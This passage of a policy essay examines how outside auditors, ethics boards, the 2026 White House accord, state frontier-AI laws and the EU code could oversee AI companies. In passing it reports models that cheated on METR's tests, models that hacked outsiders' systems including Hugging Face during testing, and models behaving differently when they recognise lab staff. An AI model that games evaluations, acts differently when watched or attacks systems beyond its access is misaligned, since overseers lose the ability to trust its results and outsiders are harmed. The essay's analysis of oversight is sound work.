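The 14% is best read as a minimum, because a company counts as not responding if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces the fix without crediting the people who found the flaw. Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly, since announcing a fix helps attackers find the flaw in older versions and shows customers that the product was faulty. But even if companies had silently dealt with half of the other 154 findings, 77 significant risks would still lack a proportionate response. Outsiders also cannot confirm silent fixes, which is itself a problem.

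Governments did not fill the gap. The paper reports that 40 of the 211 findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the results, like those that oversight bodies use for food, drugs and transport.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how such a procedure might work. The company would document each correction, and the reviewers would then retest, including for new faults the correction had caused. For the cyberattack model, they would check that a new filter stops the original attack without making the model refuse to help a hospital repair its network. The full report would go to both the company and the body that supervises the reviewers, so management could not keep an unwelcome result to itself.

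### Who pays the reviewer

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, as it discloses on its About METR page. Most auditors can't fund themselves through donations, though, and the companies that have promised the White House external audits are due to hire the auditors themselves.

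The best evidence on what happens when a client chooses and pays its auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in 473 plants that tested a different arrangement.

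The researchers left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not just from which auditors took part.

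Plants also polluted less once auditors reported honestly. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

A client that can dismiss its auditor will tend to get favourable reports, even when the auditor is qualified and the law requires the audit, and this applies to AI too. AI companies could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose the auditor. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. The body might also give several auditors a model with a planted flaw and see which of them report it.

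Other parts of the trial are harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure smoke from a chimney twice and expect similar numbers, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on a single choice about how to treat cheating. Back-checks work only if the testers first agree on what to measure. Gujarat also had enough plants and auditors to make random assignment meaningful. If only two organisations in the world can properly test a model for biological risk, choosing between them at random achieves little.

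Gujarat's regulator could also order plants to close, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the auditors stopped lying for them. Honest reports about AI models might have much less effect if nobody has the authority to act on them. Because the researchers made all their changes at once, the trial can't show whether an AI scheme that copied only the central fund would work.

METR's experience suggests that independent funding might not be enough to make an AI auditor independent. The companies it reviews don't fund it, but it still let them withdraw quietly and chose its disputes carefully, because it needs them to grant it access again. An auditor needs secure access as well as secure funding. A contract lasting several years, which the company could not end over an unfavourable report, would provide much of both.

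### Can outside reviewers do the job?

Very few people are qualified for this work. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team. People with these skills could probably earn far more at an AI company. Charnock and colleagues reply that demand for assessments should attract more people over time, and that standard contracts and shared methods would reduce the work in each assessment. In the meantime, it makes sense for the available experts to focus on the few most advanced developers. Even a small team can be useful, as one METR employee found several unknown flaws in three weeks.

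Evaluation methods may also be falling behind the models. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with AI laboratory employees. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones do not, which makes these differences harder to detect.

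Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor inside the company could do both by reading records of real work and designing tests for dangers that have not yet appeared. Neither method would fully solve the problem, and METR is right to say so when it doubts its own results.

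The worry about leaks is easier to answer, because reviewers can restrict who knows what. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Working at the company's offices is safer still, because reviewers can use the company's computers and take no files away. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A company employee may face no such restriction, so the evaluator could be the smaller risk in that respect.

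Reviews also create evidence that could be used against a company in court. After the American bank Capital One had a data breach, a federal court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. A company that invites reviewers may therefore be giving future plaintiffs a list of its faults, while a careless rival has no such list. Confidentiality agreements help only a little, since a court can override them. It would be better for every major developer to undergo review.

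Working inside a company can also make reviewers too friendly to it. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo has a similar fear, but he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give them that access without risking capture, and bank supervisors face the same difficulty. In the United States, some senior examiners cannot work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. AI evaluators could accept a similar rule and rotate between companies, so that nobody spends years working with the same company's staff.

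A related dispute is over what a company may redact. Amodei would let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose of external review. That goes too far, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use a report on a flaw in a monitoring system to evade that system. But the company shouldn't be the only judge of what is sensitive. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

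The public may also read a narrow review as general approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment can protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to change how employers behave. METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and a careless reader could easily miss that.

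Reviewers can make this mistake less likely by listing what they did not examine next to their main conclusion, and by refusing to let a company quote one without the other. A hospital deciding whether to buy the cyberattack model would then see if the testers looked only at biological risks and never tried to use the model against a network like the hospital's.

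## What do laws and government agreements now require?

Most outside reviewers still work at a company's invitation, but that is starting to change. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. Developers that have signed a European code must already let outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. None of these measures requires a company to create an ethics board or gives such a board a vote on a release.

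### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, after models at several of the companies broke into outsiders' systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's December statement names SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

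Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The companies agreed the dates on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
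| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Have directors receive reports from staff and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

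The last two layers are the most useful, because together they take an outsider's findings past management to the directors.

The auditors, however, are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor hired on time may have little to audit at first. If the company asks the auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be checking its own work. The board committee might also hold its first review before the auditor has reported anything. The companies promised only to "aim to" hold that review, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

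The accord doesn't define "independent" for either the auditor or the committee. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the company, and outside checks on their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from rules that favour accredited firms, but her main point can be checked against the accord's text and is correct.

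The same gap matters for the board committee. Stock exchanges usually consider directors independent if they have no significant job or business tie with the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who meet that definition if he disagreed with them. An independent committee at Meta would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI's safety committee, whose members belong to a separate nonprofit.

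The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss its deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely advertised an independent audit could still be in legal trouble, but one that admitted it was late would probably be safe.

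The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the accord achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows for both views, since it states that turning the four layers into law over time "may make sense".

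### What the binding rules have in common

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the most demanding parts of SB 315 do not apply until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

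| Rule | Who has the main duties | Role for outsiders | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditor and independent directors | Dates above | None |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Company describes how it uses third parties | 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
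| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus an annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | External evaluation, for those who signed the code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

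The state laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model before selling anything would also escape most of the duties.

Each law requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. In California and New York, the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a self-described commitment, not an audit requirement. But California also requires the company to follow its own framework, so a developer that voluntarily promises in its framework to have outsiders test every major model is legally required to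 do so.

The laws' narrow definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's casualty threshold as 100 people, while Latham & Watkins treat the three definitions as the same.

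A model that helps a criminal plan a cyberattack might not qualify, even if the attack shuts down hospitals across a state, because the criminal directing the attack counts as human oversight. The company would have to plan for the risk that the model attacks on its own, but perhaps not for the more familiar risk that people misuse it. The accord is broader here because it covers cybersecurity whether or not a human is overseeing the model, and the European code is broader too.

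Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so that rule would not have helped during the week when OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking Hugging Face.

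### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois House had passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Supporters had also wanted mandatory audits in California and New York but did not get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

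A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority.

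The law settles several questions that the accord leaves open. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to work on company premises and take no copies.

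The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This improves on METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which the companies could block publication. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information it examined and any conflicts of interest, so readers can see how thorough the audit was. The company still chooses the redactions, and according to Latham & Watkins, even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy.

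Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors suggests this is a serious weakness even when the law requires the audit. A ban on paying auditors according to the result of the audit doesn't stop them from wanting to be hired again. Illinois could fix this without changing much else in the law by letting a state agency assign auditors from an approved list.

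The audit is also limited because it checks compliance with the law, and much of that compliance consists of following a framework the company wrote itself. Suppose the framework allows release when safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts, but a careful expert would require 99.9%. A company that measured 91% and released the model could pass its audit. The auditor might recommend a stricter threshold, but the company wouldn't have to adopt it.

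The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $3 million in about half an hour, and a thorough audit might cost more than the maximum fine for a first failure to have one, which is $1 million. Few companies would openly refuse an audit, because the attorney general's lawsuit would be embarrassing and customters might leave. But the fine gives them little reason to pay for more than the minimum. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so a person harmed by a model could not use it against the company.

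It is also unclear whether there will be enough auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But Latham & Watkins expects accountants to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI researchers to lack experience of formal audits. Legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028, and clarified what an auditor must know after several groups, including Anthropic, raised concerns.

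The extra year helps, but the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. A useful first public report probably won't appear until late 2028.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the EU published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

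The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

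The second exception is sensible while experts are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The European Commission's AI Office should therefore ask what the company offered and whom it turned down. The code also requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to the model after its release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.

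OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has promised the White House an external auditor but has not accepted the European terms on external evaluators. Microsoft and Amazon have accepted those terms but have not promised the White House an external auditor.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine in Illinois. The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model and restrict the model's sale in Europe. These powers make the European regime the strongest of the four binding ones, at least on paper, and the only one under which a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market.

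A company that sells in both Illinois and Europe will need both the Illinois audit and the European evaluation. They would catch different faults in the cyberattack model. European evaluators would attack its safeguards before the launch. The Illinois auditor would come later and check whether the company had run the tests it promised and whether anyone had the authority to act on the results.

### Rules for the auditors

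Some states have also started to regulate the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, which would check developers' safety practices. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. The coalition campaigned for these measures, and its comparison with financial auditing is somewhat optimistic. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts, as evidence that auditors have reputations to lose, but a reputation worth billions did not stop the firm from approving those accounts.

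In Virginia, compulsory licensing is still a proposal. HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study it and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

Audits remain voluntary at the federal level. Illinois's law lets a company comply by following federal rules that the state considers substantially equivalent. The accord would probably not qualify in its present form, because it has no reporting duties and nobody can enforce it. If a federal law required weaker audits and overrode state laws, the country could end up with less outside scrutiny than Illinois alone requires.

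### Do mandates make voluntary boards unnecessary?

A company might reasonably ask why it should pay for an ethics board once the law requires it to hire an auditor. Experts' time is limited, and a second body that asks for the same documents could slow everyone down without finding anything new.

This argument works against a board whose only job is to check compliance, but it is weak against most of the boards that companies have created. Face recognition on police cameras, erotic chats with minors and careless handling of hospital records all harm people, but none is likely to kill 50 people in one incident, so the state laws' catastrophic-risk rules would probably not have covered any of them. Auditors also don't make decisions. When the safeguards on the cyberattack model work most of the time, an auditor can confirm how often they work, but the state laws leave management to judge whether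 that is good enough.

Mandates may also make voluntary bodies more effective. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document their safety practices to making them show that the practices work. Boards can use that evidence. For example, Anthropic's trustees will be able to compare management's claims with a signed audit report. A mandate also weakens the objection that outside review puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because careless rivals above the threshold have to pay for an audit too.

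Europe's rules for social media offer some support for this view. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms, and Meta's Oversight Board kept overruling the company after the act came into force. The act also gives users the right to take disputes to certified outside bodies. The board's trust helped pay to set one up, so the law created new work for people who had learned the job on a voluntary board.

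Sceptics expect the audits to produce paperwork instead. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and it advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers. Cooley sells advice on such audits, but the worry is realistic. If engineers learn that a frank memo may end up in court, they may write fewer of them, and the auditor and the board will then know less.

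The laws may also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every major model breaks the law if it allows only three, while a promise to "consider external input where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Annual audits will give companies' lawyers good reason to delete specific commitments like the four weeks, because the auditor must report every material deviation.

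*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-writers, gives the best defence of letting companies write their own frameworks. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in methods that soon stop working, but waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. California's law lets companies design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which is then used to improve later rules. Co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee, now works for the company but did this work at Carnegie.

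That is a good reason not to fix the details of a safety test in law, but it doesn't justify leaving out basic terms of access. The time outsiders need with a model may change from year to year, but the rules on whether they may publish an unfavourable result should not. States could require every framework to state how much time and access outside testers get and who can block their report. A vague promise would then be a violation in itself. In the meantime, anyone can compare the frameworks that companies publish before and after the first Illinois audits. The sceptics will have been right if the specific commitments to outsiders have disappeared.

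## When should a company adopt external governance?

Most duties in the American state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Nearly every AI start-up is far below that threshold and can choose when to bring in outsiders. A start-up has almost nothing to show them in its first month, but by the time it has a product worth reviewing, its founders may no longer have the votes to give outsiders real power.

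### Promises made before the money arrives

Even sincere people can have reasons to go back on their promises. For example, a government might promise a tax cut to firms that build factories. Once the firms have built them, the government can raise more money by withdrawing the cut, and firms that expect this won't build. The policy that looks best in advance often stops looking best once people have acted on it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. According to the Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), it can arise even if the government and its citizens want the same things.

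The founders of an AI company can face the same problem. Suppose they recruit safety researchers by promising to delay any model that outside testers find dangerous. The promise helps them hire and costs them no sales that year. Three years later, testers find a serious flaw, and a three-month delay would cost $30 million in sales. Even if the founders meant what they promised, they now have a strong reason to release the model. Researchers who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, so even honest founders gain little by making it.

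A commitment device helps by limiting what the founders can do three years later. The researchers have better grounds to believe the founders' promises if breaking them would mean defying directors appointed by a trust. Such a device is also easier to set up before the company takes outside money. Investors who buy shares afterwards know the terms and can offer a lower price or walk away, while those who have already invested may see the same terms as a loss and fight them. Schuett and colleagues warn of "mission drift", in which new investors who care more about profit gradually change what the company works towards. DeepMind's founders had far less leverage when they sought autonomy years after selling the company to Google.

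The main objection is that rules which are hard to change leave people less able to respond to surprises. Countries such as New Zealand, Sweden and Britain avoided this problem in monetary policy by specifying only the goal, stable prices, and giving the decisions to independent central bankers. Founders can do something similar by settling a body's purpose and powers early and leaving its members to judge each model. The comparison is slightly too favorable to ethics boards, because anyone can judge a central bank's results by the inflation rate, but there is no agreed measure of whether a board was right to allow a release.

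### How founders lose the votes

When a company raises money, it usually issues new shares, so its existing owners end up with a smaller part of a larger company. Suppose the founders start with all the shares, each share carries one vote, and new investors get 20% of the company in each funding round. The founders keep 80% of their previous share of the votes each time, so after *n* rounds they have 0.8ⁿ of the votes.

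Suppose also that it takes more than half the votes to adopt a new governance arrangement and two-thirds to repeal it.

| Funding rounds so far | Founders' votes | Can they adopt it alone? | Can they repeal it alone? | Can they block a repeal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 64% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 51.2% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 41.0% | No | No | Yes |
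| 5 | 32.8% | No | No | No |

After the fourth round, the founders can no longer bind the company alone and need allies with just over 9% of the votes. If each round sold 30% of the company, they would lose that power after the second round, when they would hold 49%.

Until the second funding round, founders can cancel any governance they have created (see the repeal column), so a trust they set up on the first day doesn't yet restrain them. They can fix this by giving an outsider one special share whose holder must consent to any repeal.

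Real founders usually lose their majority sooner than in the example. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which covers rounds between 2021 and 2025, reports that the median founding team held about 56% of the company after a seed round, 36% after a Series A, which is normally the next large round, and 16.1% after a Series C. Founders of AI companies held 27.3% at Series B, compared with 21.8% for other founders. The total used for these percentages includes shares set aside for employees. Some of those shares carry no votes yet, so the founders' share of the votes is somewhat higher, but the typical team probably still loses its majority at Series A.

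Control of the board of directors tends to move in the same direction. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, studied 7,780 start-ups backed by venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Founders and other executives controlled the board in 47% of companies at the first financing. At the second, neither they nor the investors had a majority in 36% of companies. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. Investors may also have a right to block certain decisions, even when founders hold 80% of the votes.

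Special voting shares let founders keep control for much longer. If each founder's share carries ten votes and every other share carries one, founders who own 41% of the company have 87% of the votes. If each funding round dilutes their stake by 20%, they keep a majority of the votes until the eleventh round. This gives them much more time to adopt external governance, but also to repeal it. Founders with such shares therefore have an even greater need to give an outsider a consent right if they want others to believe their promises.

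Founders in general have also gained bargaining power over investors. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of start-ups first financed in 2003, but in only about 25% of those first financed in 2013. They link this to the growing supply of private capital. A company that investors are competing to fund may be able to insist on strong governance terms quite late, and Anthropic created its trust's special stock while closing a funding round in 2023. But few founders can know in their first year whether investors will be this eager three years later.

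### Changing a product before it spreads

Products also become harder to change as they spread. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He concluded that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

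Axon's ethics board, for example, helped keep face recognition off its body cameras in 2019, before the company had sold the feature. If police forces had already bought it, Axon would have had to break contracts to follow the same advice.

The dilemma supports both acting early and waiting. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, an industry analyst, says in TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* that it is hard to know whether an AI system does the right thing until it is in use, but also hard to audit one that has been running for years.

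Collingridge recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stopping any one technology from becoming too entrenched. An AI company could offer a model over the internet, where it can withdraw access, before letting customers download a copy. It could also sign one-year contracts instead of ten-year ones. Genus and Stirling add that people can avoid big mistakes by studying similar decisions, even when they know little about the new technology. An early reviewer of a medical app could therefore learn a lot from DeepMind's trouble with hospital records.

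### Stanford's review of research before it begins

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI projects at about the earliest possible moment. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020, and researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute must complete it before they receive the money. Unlike an institutional review board, the review considers harm to people outside the study.

Applicants submit their proposal with a short statement that names the risks to society and the design choices that will reduce them. After the institute selects proposals on merit, at least two academics from different fields read each one, and the panel either approves it or asks the team to respond. The panel then sends a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

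*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 41 proposals the panel reviewed. The panel asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones. It eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to a design that assumed a teacher would be in the room.

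Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which employers could use to watch their staff. The team promised to take privacy seriously but named no design features that would protect it. After a discussion, the researchers made a modest concession, agreeing to explain the importance of the sensor's privacy protections in every paper they published.

Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging, but they may have been willing partly because the review demanded little. Some had applied because the programme included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most engineers. The survey can't show whether the projects did less harm.

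The review has at least proved practical. By November 2024, it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80% of projects) and deliberate misuse (61%). In one case, researchers building a tool to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help.

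A start-up could copy the method by withholding something a project needs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might withhold permission to hire, and an AI company could also withhold computing time. A start-up's founders usually want the project to go ahead and, unlike the applicants at Stanford, they control the money, so someone else, such as an independent director, should confirm that the team has answered the reviewers.

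The panel also had to change its form because early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. Founders would be tempted to do the same, but they would find it harder if the form required them to say what their team will change.

### The case for waiting

A company of ten people may have no product, and its plans could change completely within six months. An ethics board would have little to examine, and nobody would have time to prepare its papers or answer its questions. At the rates Axon paid, a board of five that met twice a year would cost $75,000 in fees alone, which could cover much of an engineer's salary. Enderle (2022), in *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board*, argues that most companies lack the resources for a viable board and would end up with more form than substance.

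Founders of a new company are also likely to appoint their friends to the board, because they know few experts, can offer little money, and want people who believe in the company. If the board then fills its own seats, the effects of a careless choice in the first year can last a decade.

Rules written too early may address the wrong dangers. When OpenAI first had a "Critical" model, its framework still had no safeguard standards for such models. If a leading developer could not write its rules before it needed them, a start-up has little chance of writing good safety tests for products it hasn't yet invented.

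These are good reasons not to create a standing board or fix detailed tests at founding, but much weaker reasons to put off the legal terms. A clause that reserves a future trust's right to elect directors takes some lawyers' time to draft, but it needs no staff and doesn't depend on what the company eventually builds. Founders can also choose the trustees later, as long as someone independent can stop the founders from deleting the clause in the meantime.

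### What small companies already do

Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI development* (2022). The 225 responses came from firms with an average of 36 employees. Of the firms they analysed, 58% had written ethical principles for AI, as did about 75% of those with more than 50 employees.

Many had also made sacrifices for their principles. Of the 93 firms that had principles, 37 said they had turned down business as a result, 33 had stopped using some training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half reported at least one of these. So small companies can restrain themselves even when no regulator requires it.

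Only 6% of the firms contacted responded, and those proud of their conduct were probably more willing to answer. Outsiders did not check the answers. The survey covered principles rather than external governance, and its closest question was about expert advice, which 35% had sought.

Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and about 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The larger partner may have insisted on better behaviour, or may have preferred start-ups that already behaved well. If the first explanation is right, big customers and suppliers could require better behaviour from start-ups, as Stanford's institute does from its researchers.

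Founders who worry that restraint will put investors off can take some reassurance from a survey with 376 responses in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024). Startups that took costly steps, such as dropping data or refusing business, tended to raise more funding later, while having an ethics policy had no relationship with later funding. Investors may see costly steps as a sign of a well-run company. But firms with generous investors can also better afford to refuse a customer, so this does not prove that restraint attracts money.

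### Which moment suits which form?

At founding, a company needs legal terms more than advisers. It can become a public benefit corporation, create a special share that protects its governance, and list the governance steps it will take later. The founders might give the share to a friend who will consent to anything. A university or a professional trustee would be a safer holder, especially if its only job at first is to refuse any repeal of the governance terms.

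A company's first outside investment is a good reason to add an independent director. Ewens and Malenko found that such directors typically join after the second financing and hold the deciding vote between founders and investors. They are more common where an early investor has a record of replacing chief executives, which suggests that founders and investors use them to protect themselves from each other. But these directors don't necessarily protect anyone else, because their vote doesn't change the outcome if founders and investors both want a fast launch. The company should therefore give this director a specific duty to oversee safety and send them test results directly.

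Outside review becomes worthwhile when a product first affects people who didn't choose it. Pelz-Sharpe would audit AI that makes decisions about someone's finances, health or freedom, but not AI that reads numbers from a form. It is better to start the review when the product first uses a real person's data, even if no one is paying for it yet. If a company calls its first users a "pilot" and postpones the review until it starts selling, the product may already have made thousands of real decisions. DeepMind, for instance, set up its health panel only after people had raised concerns about patients' data.

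A company should adopt outside testing, and let someone outside management pause a model's use, once the model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Companies can manipulate this threshold, and may also honestly misjudge whether a model has reached it. If the threshold had been 50-hour tasks, whether GPT-5.6 Sol met it would have depended entirely on how METR treated cheating. Companies would be wiser to act as soon as any reasonable estimate crosses the threshold. The threshold must also apply to internal use, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before their release.

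After a serious incident, a company can adopt external governance more easily because staff, customers and investors all want change, but it is also most likely to create a board for show. It first needs an outside investigation in which the investigators decide which dates and documents to examine. It can then use the findings to design a permanent body, rather than recruiting eminent people in a week to satisfy reporters. A company whose chatbot has harmed a teenager needs experts on that danger, but it should not build the body entirely around them, because the next failure may be of another kind, such as a data leak.

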